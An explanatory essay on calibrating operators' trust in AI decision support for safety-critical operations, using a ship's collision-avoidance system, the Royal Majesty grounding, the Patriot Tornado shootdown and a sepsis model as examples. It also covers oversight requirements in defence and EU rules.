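# Calibrating operators' trust in AI decision support for safety-critical operations

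## What calibrated trust means and what the operator has to judge

Calibrated trust in a machine matches how trustworthy the machine is, and changes when its trustworthiness changes. Researchers on industrial automation developed the idea from the 1980s onwards, because people in control rooms and cockpits kept relying on automatic systems that had failed and refusing to use others that worked. The same problem now arises with AI systems that assess situations or recommend actions for people on duty on a ship's bridge, in a power grid's control centre or on a hospital ward.

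Suppose a ship's officer is alone on watch at 3:10 a.m. in the approaches to a busy strait. An AI collision-avoidance system, which combines radar, cameras and the position signals that other vessels transmit, recommends a turn of 20 degrees to starboard. In about two minutes it will be too late for the turn to help. The officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, check it against the radar and the view from the window, or reject it and steer by her own judgement.

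The officer is the operator, the person on duty who receives the AI's output and answers for what she does with it. The system is decision support because she may accept, check or reject its advice. Its authority level, meaning how much it may do without her consent, is low because it can only display and recommend. She has to judge whether this recommendation, about these vessels in tonight's rain, is sound enough to act on without a check, while the system's general quality is a question for whoever bought it. The answer depends partly on whether the situation falls within the system's operating conditions, the environment, inputs and tasks for which its makers designed and tested it. Heavy rain and small fishing boats without transmitters may fall outside them.

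### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will help accomplish the task, when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be relied on for a given task in given conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's output, whether she follows it, checks it or rejects it.

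The most influential account of how belief, attitude, intention and action fit together comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They argue that an operator's beliefs about the system shape her attitude towards it, and they call this attitude trust. Trust combines with workload, perceived risk and her confidence in her own skill to form an intention. Whether she acts on it depends on the time and effort available. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) defines trust more narrowly, as the extent to which a person believes that the AI's outputs are correct or useful for the present goal in the present situation. The narrower sense is easier to compare with a measured property of the system. The broader one still matters because Lee and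 See cite evidence that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse.

When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. This is over-trust, which means trusting a system more than its trustworthiness in the present conditions justifies. Under-trust is the reverse. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trustworthiness can also fall without any fault in a machine. In Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Trustworthy AI*, a former Royal Navy captain describes recovering a small boat to his ship in confined waters. He had a well-briefed plan and an experienced team, but then an inexperienced coxswain took over the boat. The team could no longer do what the plan required, the others carried on as before,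 and the whole ship was in danger. No AI was involved, but the same thing happens when one sensor in a larger system degrades and the operator does not know.

An operator's reliance on a system can also differ from their trust in it. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Lee and See report an experiment in which people kept relying on faulty automation because they had learned of the fault in advance. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not. An officer who follows the recommendation at ten past three may therefore trust it, or may have run out of time to do anything else, and an observer on the bridge could not tell which.

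In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and found it hard to tell the three apart. They were judging an unfamiliar task, so the result may not carry over to trained operators, but it is still a reason to be careful with an operator's answer when the only question is "do you trust it?"

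### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into three kinds of information.

- **Performance** is what the system does: its record, its reliability, how predictable it is. The officer has seen it handle forty crossings this month.
- **Process** is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation. She knows, say, that it gives more weight to transmitted positions than to radar echoes.
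- **Purpose** is what the designers meant it for, and whether the present use falls within that intent. Perhaps they had large merchant ships in open water in mind.

Operators reason from one kind of information about a system to another. An officer who notices that the system is slow to pick up small boats may infer that it relies on transmitted positions, and therefore that its designers had merchant traffic in mind. When such inferences clash with what she sees, she trusts the system less. Trust based on only one kind of information also tends to be fragile. Someone who knows only the system's track record cannot tell whether its first odd behavior is a harmless quirk or a sign of failure.

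Operators can have faith in automation before they have seen how it performs, the reverse of the order in which trust often develops between people. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started out with a high level of faith in it. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and does not develop in fixed stages. On an officer's first night with a new system, that information may be little more than the manual and what the previous watch said about it.

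Some influences on trust are not clearly connected to any of the three. More realistic imagery in a target-detection aid raised trust and reliance, and pilots followed advice more blindly when it came with detailed pictures. For this reason, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives a stricter criterion from earlier work, that trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An officer who trusts the system the right amount because its display looks sharp is right by luck, since the display will look just as sharp when the radar feed fails.

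### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three measures to describe how well trust matches capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, and it is poor when capability varies widely but trust hardly changes. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right component at the right moment.

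A hypothetical example shows how the first two differ. Suppose a ship spends equal time in three kinds of water, and each officer's trust is the percentage of recommendations she expects to be sound.

| Waters | Recommendations that are sound | Officer A's trust | Officer B's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Shipping lane | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Among fishing boats | 64% | 82% | 54% |
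| Average | 84% | 84% | 74% |

Officer A's trust is exactly right on average, so a questionnaire about the system as a whole would show perfect calibration. Yet among the fishing boats, where checking is most useful, she over-trusts the system by 18 points. Officer B under-trusts it by 10 points everywhere. She does some needless checking, but she knows where the danger is, and raising her trust by 10 points across the board would correct the error. Officer A has to learn how the system's reliability differs from one stretch of water to another.

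Specificity has two forms. One is functional specificity, which means trusting each function of a system separately. The officer may trust the system to detect large ships but doubt its choice of manoeuvre. People can make such distinctions. In laboratory studies of process control, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

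Temporal specificity means that trust follows capability from moment to moment, which is harder. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how operators' trust moves after a fault. The largest effect comes at once and a residue persists, fading exponentially. The time-series model built on this accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. In the simplest equation of this type, with *T* for trust, *C* for capability and τ for the time constant,

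dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

a small τ means trust that adjusts quickly. Put invented numbers on the bridge: a squall cuts the system's capability from 90 to 60, the officer's trust starts at 90, and τ is ten minutes. After two minutes her trust is 60 + 30e^(−0.2), or about 85. The time for the turn has gone and her trust has covered a sixth of the distance.

If operators adjust their trust only after failures, it will always lag in this way. Lee and See suggest that operators learn how the surroundings affect the system. Pilots who knew that a flight-path predictor was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the predictor and the raw data. An officer who knows that rain degrades the radar can lower her trust when the rain starts, before the first bad recommendation. More generally, Tomsett and colleagues argue that where every decision carries high stakes, people must be able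 to set their trust quickly and case by case.

### Use, misuse and disuse

Errors of trust cause harm when they lead operators to rely on automation too much or too little. The standard terms for how people handle automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Use* is voluntarily switching the automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped.

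The best-known form of misuse is automation bias, which means following automated advice against available evidence, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The officer would make the first error if she followed advice to turn to starboard even though she could see a fishing boat there, and the second if she overlooked the boat because the screen did not show it.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as the common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous event is. In a hypothetical example, 5 of 1,000 encounters with other vessels are dangerous. A collision alarm catches all 5 but also sounds in 5% of the 995 harmless encounters, which makes about 50 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven is real. An officer who starts to ignore the alarm because most of its warnings have been false will probably ignore the real ones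 too.

Parasuraman and Riley add a fourth term, *abuse*, for designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. If a shipping company cuts the bridge team to one because it has AI monitoring, and the officer has no time to check anything, it makes little sense to blame the result on her misplaced trust.

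### Understandable and governable

A system is understandable if the operator can tell, in the time available, what an output is based on and when it is likely to be wrong. This is separate from accuracy. An alarm that sounds whenever another vessel comes within half a mile is easy to understand but nearly useless in a crowded harbour. A neural network might choose the right manoeuvre 98 times in 100 but give the officer no way of knowing whether its current choice is wrong. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in automation that separate the two, with one stage for the operator's ability to understand and predict the system and another for the system's ability to do its task.

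Tomsett and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what understanding adds. An image classifier labels an enemy vehicle, and an accompanying explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, so she can discount the label without knowing the classifier's overall accuracy. However, the algorithms that perform best are sometimes the hardest to understand. Lee and See thought that a simpler, less capable system might serve the operator better in some circumstances, but they left open which ones.

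A system is governable if people can detect unwanted behaviour and restrict, override or switch off the system in time, though official definitions differ in detail. Governability, too, is independent of accuracy. Suppose the collision-avoidance system could turn the ship itself and nearly always did so correctly, but an override took forty seconds to act. The officer could not stop a rare wrong turn in time. People can also govern a system whose accuracy is in doubt. Frazer-Nash Consultancy suggests that where testing cannot give enough assurance, the risk can be managed by limiting where a vessel operates or by keeping a human aboard to supervise. Some designs also use a trust parameter, a running estimate of the system's trustworthiness that the operator sees and that helps to set the authority level.

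A system can be governable even if a person does not make every final decision. Lee and See recommend giving the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions, because an operator may have no time to act. In those cases, people have to exercise control earlier, when they decide where and when the system may run.

### Appropriate reliance as the aim

The goal of calibrating trust is appropriate reliance, which means that operators follow the system where it deserves trust and check or reject its output where it does not. This can mean trusting the system less. For example, if rain has degraded the radar, a display change that makes the officer more confident makes the ship less safe. Lee and See first advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and Ventura and colleagues likewise deny that higher trust is desirable in itself.

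General suspicion of automation is no substitute for calibrated trust. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result surprised researchers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

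One bad outcome also does not prove that the operator was wrong to rely on the system, because relying on an imperfect system can be the best available policy and still lead to some errors. Judging reliance therefore means considering what the operator could have known at the time. Benk and Sokol doubt that calibration is the right aim where the goals and options are unclear, but they are clearer in a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. The officer might do best to follow the recommendation at once on a clear night in open water, but in tonight's rain, among small boats without transmitters, she should spend her two minutes checking it.

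## Why good test results do not settle whether to rely on an output

Before a shipping company buys a collision-avoidance system, the makers test it in simulators and at sea and report how often its recommendations were sound. Suppose they report 96% (an invented figure, like the other examples set on the officer's bridge). Even if they tested honestly and thoroughly, the chance that the recommendation now on the officer's screen is sound can be far from 96%.

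### A right action can rest on a wrong reading

In an early trial, an autonomous Royal Navy vessel was crossing the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland, at speed on a clear day with empty water around it. It stopped dead, alarming the people aboard, and a Coastguard helicopter then flew past the bow at 100 knots and a height of 100 feet. The helicopter carried an AIS transmitter, which ships use to broadcast their position and speed, and the vessel's software had mistaken it for a vessel on the surface. Frazer-Nash Consultancy, which describes the incident briefly, judges that giving way was probably the correct response to an unknown vessel crossing ahead at 100 knots.

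The consultancy divides a decision into four steps: observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Testers can repeat a situation many times and watch what the system does, which gives them assurance about deciding and acting but tells them much less about observing and orienting. A tester who scored only actions might have counted the Solent stop as a success. The consultancy therefore calls a right action based on a wrong interpretation "more insidious" than an obvious error, which people can see and correct.

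The same misreading can do harm in different circumstances. If another ship had been following close behind in a narrow channel, an emergency stop for a helicopter could have caused a collision. On the officer's bridge, the AI might mistake a patch of rain for a ship and recommend a turn to starboard. The turn happens to avoid a fishing boat that the AI has not detected. The officer looks out, sees the boat and agrees with the advice. She now believes the system can find small boats in the rain, and she will check less carefully next time.

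People working together usually guard against misreading a situation by saying their interpretation aloud. A Royal Navy officer of the watch tells the captain what he has seen, how it is moving, which rule applies and what he intends to do, so the captain can challenge any part of it before the ship turns. If a screen shows only "20 degrees to starboard", the officer can challenge the turn but not the reasoning behind it.

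Some misreadings are harmless. For example, it does no harm for the software to mistake other objects for ships if all of those objects call for the same manoeuvre as a ship would. But confirming this requires finding out what the software misreads, which a record of successful actions does not show.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues describe a model trained to name types of military vehicle, while the analyst who uses it wants to know how dangerous an enemy force is. Confusing two vehicles that look alike lowers the model's score by the same amount whether they carry the same weapons or very different ones.

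### Conditions drift from those tested

Test results describe how a system performed on the cases in the test. Tomsett and colleagues list reasons why later cases differ in a military operation. Developers train the system on data from earlier operations, but the environment and the enemy's behaviour then change, and the enemy may deliberately tamper with the data. Nobody has time during the operation to clean and label enough new data for retraining. No one can guarantee the system's performance on inputs unlike its training data, however much of the old data the developers used. These are expectations, illustrated with hypothetical examples. Merchant ships rarely face such an adversary, but they do sail from summer into winter and between coasts with different traffic. Software can detect some of these changes while it runs.

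Other changes do not show up in the sensor data. Suppose a hazard detector raises an alarm for 95% of real hazards (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95% of harmless contacts (its specificity). The ship using it moves from a crowded strait, where 20% of contacts are hazards, to open sea, where 1% are. For every 10,000 contacts, the arithmetic is as follows.

| | Strait (20% hazards) | Open sea (1% hazards) |
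|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 1,900 | 95 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Alarms that are correct | 83% | 16% |
| All contacts classified correctly | 95% | 95% |

The detector works exactly as well in both places, and its overall accuracy is 95% in both. Yet an alarm that was right five times in six is now wrong five times in six. With *p* for the share of contacts that are hazards, the chance that an alarm is correct is

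0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The calculation is easier to do on watch with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so they rise from 1:4 to 19:4 in the strait and from 1:99 to 19:99 in open sea. At the break-even point, where 5% of contacts are hazards, half of all alarms are correct.

An alarm in open sea is still worth a look through the binoculars, because there is a 16% chance of a hazard, though that chance may not justify a violent turn without looking first. Among contacts that raise no alarm, 100 of 7,700 are hazards in the strait, or about 1 in 77, compared with 5 of 9,410 in open sea, or about 1 in 1,900. The officer can therefore rely more on an alarm in the strait and more on the absence of one in open sea.

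Epic Systems, a large American medical-records software company, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays, so about 12% of the alerts were correct. Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently,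 which may explain part of the gap, but Epic's figures would still have badly misled a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert.

### An average does not say which output is wrong

Even if conditions match the tests, the few wrong outputs may look just like the right ones. Errors also tend to occur in runs, because one broken part can make every output wrong until somebody repairs it. Two accidents show how hard it is for the people on duty to judge whether to rely on an output, although neither machine was an AI system in today's sense.

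In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when its navigation went wrong and its crew failed to notice. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the satellite positioning (GPS) receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed without allowing for wind and current. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to recognise the switch. Wind and sea pushed the ship slowly westward, and the following evening it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

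The officers could have seen that something was wrong. The receiver's small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them, although they plotted the receiver's position on a chart every hour. On the last evening the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. He had also failed to find a buoy that marked the shipping lane, but he told the master he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy.

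The crew spent most of the watch at the central console, where they could not see the GPS failure. The receiver was in the chart room behind them. Its audible warning lasted one second, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The map on the console looked the same as before. As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning, it used the same compass and speed data as the autopilot, so the two wrong positions matched and the alarm did not sound.

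The officers could have done several things differently. Investigators found the depth alarm set to 0 metres, the setting for harbours. At the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer would have seen Nantucket on the radar if he had widened its range from 6 to 12 miles. He could also have checked the Loran-C, a separate receiver that used radio stations on land. The master did make his officers plot their position by hand, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the plotted positions had the same error.

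The NTSB concludes that the officers may have stopped comparing sources because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. A receiver that failed only during those 33 hours would have been right 99.9% of the time over those years. The officers had seen the GPS fail before, usually for a few minutes, when the map jumped about and the position alarm sounded. They had learned to expect failures to be obvious, but this one was not. The NTSB also cites experiments in which automation biased people's decisions in similar ways.

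Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In the Patriot accidents, the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On the night of 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the British inquiry's findings.

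The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They interrogated the object electronically to learn whether it was friendly and received no reply. The computer already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check added little to the classification. As on the *Royal Majesty*, the check was not independent of the output it was meant to test.

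The operators could not see that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, which the aircraft's crew did not know about either. They had no codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the air traffic around them. The symbol also did not show how loosely the computer defined an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began to descend.

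The crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Other people controlled most of what could have prevented the shooting, such as narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq actually had, the missing codes and a safer route home for the aircraft. Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI* that an armed force cannot secure well-placed trust through reliable technology alone, because it also depends on training and organisation.

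The Register (2004) reported that a Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The system had misclassified his aircraft. A person approved the shot in both accidents, but this did not prevent them.

Operators can also trust a sound instrument too little. The *Royal Majesty*'s Loran-C showed the ship's correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. The second officer did not look at it at any point during his watch because he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. He seems to have known that it was accurate in those waters, so he perhaps neglected it more than he distrusted it.

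### When a strong record may be enough

People sensibly rely on many machines they do not understand. Few ship's officers could explain how a GPS receiver calculates a position, but they are nearly always right to rely on that position. If a task is stable and testers have measured a system's performance over many cases like the present one, the success rate in testing is a good estimate of the chance that the next output is correct, and understanding how the system works might add little.

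Checking the system's outputs can make the final decisions less accurate. The accuracy of the final decisions equals the system's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the operator corrects an error, minus the share in which she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The operator therefore improves accuracy only if she is right more often than the system when they disagree.

In one experiment, people did two tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones, with a net loss of four right answers per 100 reviews, which is a measurable case of under-trust. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the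 AI, better than either could do separately. The interface was the same in both tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discuss this experiment in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The same pattern appears in their meta-analysis, which pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

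| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |

AI advice helped people on average, but when the AI was better than the person, combining the two lost much of the AI's advantage. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. These results are evidence against the assumption that a human check always improves safety.

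These experiments do not show that a ship would be safer without its officer's judgement. The results varied enormously between experiments. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the experiments scored measures such as accuracy, whereas at sea a needless turn does far less harm than failing to detect an impending collision. A deeper difficulty is that an officer can only know whether to leave a decision to the AI by knowing whether the AI is better in the present conditions. The experimenters could work this out afterwards from the scores, but the officer has to judge it at the time. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have said that the GPS was better than they were, which would have been true on almost any night except that one.

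The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the meta-analysis's 74 papers were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 papers included this feedback. A typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice beforehand. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did worse (−0.17), though neither figure differed clearly from zero.

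The difference between results with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its outputs. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31). Explanations with feedback had an estimated gain of 0.30, but this rested on only 24 results, and plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. This is plausible but unproven, because no study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

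An operator's experience with a system may be most useful where she can find out whether its advice was sound, which she often can't do at sea. An officer who follows a recommendation to turn away from a contact in the rain may never learn whether it was a fishing boat or only rain. If the ship passes safely, she will probably count the recommendation as a good one.

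## Deciding what operators must understand and be able to control

An officer who seldom finds out whether the advice she followed was sound cannot learn from experience how far to rely on it. So somebody has to decide, before the system enters use, what she must be able to tell about its outputs and do in response to them. Official principles call for AI that is "understandable" and "governable", but engineers have trouble acting on either word. Dorton and Stanley (2023), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, ask what a software team would do differently if told to make an AI "fair and governable". The instruction is so vague that the team could claim to have followed it by fitting a stop button, writing a manual or changing nothing.

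The way out is to replace each word with statements that someone can check: who must be able to do what, in which conditions and within how many seconds. The company that will use the system and the company that makes it can get there in five steps:

1. Describe the operating conditions.
2. List the decisions the system supports and the harm from each kind of error.
3. Choose an authority level for each decision.
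4. Write down what the operator must be able to tell and to do.
5. Name the people who may change the settings.

### What the official texts require and leave open

The best-known definition of governability comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The department now keeps the announcement in a historical collection and warns that some material there may be outdated, so a supplier should confirm that the principles still apply. NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021, which Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces in full. NATO's revised 2024 strategy kept the principle and called for standards, assessment templates and testing to put it into practice.

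The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) includes Britain's principle of understanding. The ministry's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) followed with detailed rules for defence projects, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) presents both as ministry policy. According to the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), officials were considering refreshing its approach to AI in December 2025 and saw this as a chance to reaffirm the ethical principles.

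Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is the only general law among these texts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for companies seeking approval for machine-learning systems in aviation. ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, is a voluntary international specification on the controllability of automated AI systems.

| Text | What it requires | What it leaves open |
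|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense: governable | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Who or what does this, how fast, and what happens next |
| NATO: governability | Much the same, plus "appropriate human-machine interaction"; disengagement is one example of a possible step | What is appropriate, and how fast people must be able to act |
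| UK Ministry of Defence: understanding | Relevant people understand the system and its outputs, and designers build in the means | How much each role has to understand |
| European Commission: Article 14 | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, reject or reverse them, and stop the system in a safe state | How much time overseers need, what state is safe, and how to prove any of this |
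| EASA guidance | Applicants classify a system by how it divides authority with its user, and give the user explanations suited to the task | How much detail and time a particular task needs |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Designers make the system's state observable, and plan how control passes to a person and what the transfer costs | The limits for a particular system |

The American wording was originally more definite about who acts. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* called for "human or automated disengagement", but the department dropped those words from the text it adopted. Software that shut itself down without telling anyone might therefore satisfy the adopted text, though on a ship's bridge it could leave nobody steering.

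Article 14 is more specific about what a person must be able to do. Its opening paragraphs, available in INNOQ's *Article 14*, require oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. *Human oversight guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA, gives practical measures for compliance.

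The AI Act requires the company that makes a system to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness does little for an officer who has ten seconds to decide. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on the maker, does not adequately address how the system's design and the context in which people use it cause the bias.

Companies also have longer to comply than the Act first gave them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as safety functions in running an electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. For marine equipment and civil aircraft, the Act only obliges EU lawmakers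 to take requirements such as Article 14 into account when they write the rules for those sectors. The officer's employer may therefore have no direct duty under Article 14, but can still use it as a checklist.

### Conditions, decisions and errors

Under JSP 936, a British defence project must define the context in which its AI will operate and explain that context to the operators. It must also set bounds on the system's behaviour, which may limit where or when the system operates or what it does. The system will still receive unusual inputs, so the project must define and demonstrate how it responds to those that can reasonably be expected.

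An invented description for the collision-avoidance system might specify visibility of at least one nautical mile, waves below 2.5 metres, both radars working, and no more than 30 contacts within six miles. "Not for use in bad weather" would be too vague, because two officers could read it differently. Someone or something must also notice when the ship crosses each limit. Software can report a failed radar, but it may take a person to recognise that the ship has reached a fishing ground full of small boats without transmitters.

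A hypothetical case in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) shows what can happen without such a description. A drone operator has to decide whether to let her drone finish an attack by itself if the radio link fails. The target vehicles are moving fast and throwing up dust, which might prevent the AI from tracking them. She has no estimate of how well it tracks vehicles in dust, so she relies on her teammate's account of another operator's failed attempt.

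A system may also be used in conditions its makers did not design it for. When the British Ministry of Defence buys a civilian autonomous system, JSP 936 requires the project to identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for and to test for any drop in performance. A shipping company could do the same before it takes a system tested on ocean routes into coastal waters.

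The next step is to list the decisions the system supports and the harm each kind of error could cause. In this hypothetical list, the last column looks ahead to the choice of authority level.

| Decision | Possible error | Likely harm | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which radar echoes are vessels | Misses a small boat | A collision without warning | Marks contacts; the raw radar picture stays available |
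| When to sound an alarm | Warns of a harmless contact | Distraction, and later alarms ignored | Acts alone |
| Which way to turn | Turns towards an undetected boat | A collision caused by the turn | Recommends; the officer steers |
| Whether to remove a contact from the display | Removes a real vessel | The officer stops watching it | Needs the officer's consent |

Where an AI gives advice, JSP 936 also tells projects to identify the operator's other sources of information, and where those sources get their data, to find out how much influence the AI will have on the decision. Doing this would also have exposed the weakness on the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers checked the GPS against positions they had copied from it.

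### An authority level for each decision

A system may be able to make a decision that it is not permitted to make. *AI in aviation* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, applies this distinction to air taxis. Yi proposes that regulators and operators sort decisions into those a machine may make, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that a machine may make alone and people review afterwards.

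EASA's guidance has a finer scale. A Level 1 system gives a person information or supports a decision. A Level 2 system carries out actions, either as the person directs or by its own decision under supervision. A Level 3 system acts with little or no supervision. A system that recommends a turn is Level 1. If it could steer the ship while the officer watched, it would be Level 2, and she would need a quick way to take back control of the rudder.

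Different decisions in the same industry can justify different levels of operator control. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes two arrangements that railway operators are exploring. In one, the AI reschedules trains by itself, and supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the length of delay that triggers a change. In the other, dispatchers and the AI propose and check solutions together. Decisions also differ in how easily they can be undone. A dispatcher can often reverse a poor platform change, but a ship's officer cannot undo a turn that has already put the ship across another vessel's bow.

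Sometimes nobody has time to approve an action. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of hypersonic missiles, which a ship's defences may have to engage faster than a person could react. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, add cases where communications fail or where one person has too many systems to supervise. They warn that setting limits in advance, instead of approving each action, puts a much greater burden on the people who set the limits, because those people have to foresee the contingencies. A merchant ship can slow down, an option that a warship under attack lacks, so speed is a weaker reason to act without approval in collision avoidance.

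### What the operator must be able to tell

Boardman and McNeish give six dimensions of human control, developed by a NATO research team. A person needs:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
- the means to change what the system does
- time to decide and intervene
- an accurate grasp of the situation
- enough understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how it will behave

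All six are matters of degree. Someone with too little of them has only nominal control, and may take the blame for an outcome she could not have changed.

How much people need to understand about a system depends on their job. JSP 936 requires a project to identify each group that deals with the system and analyse what they do with it before deciding what they need to know. An officer on watch does not need to know how engineers trained the neural network, but the technician who updates it might.

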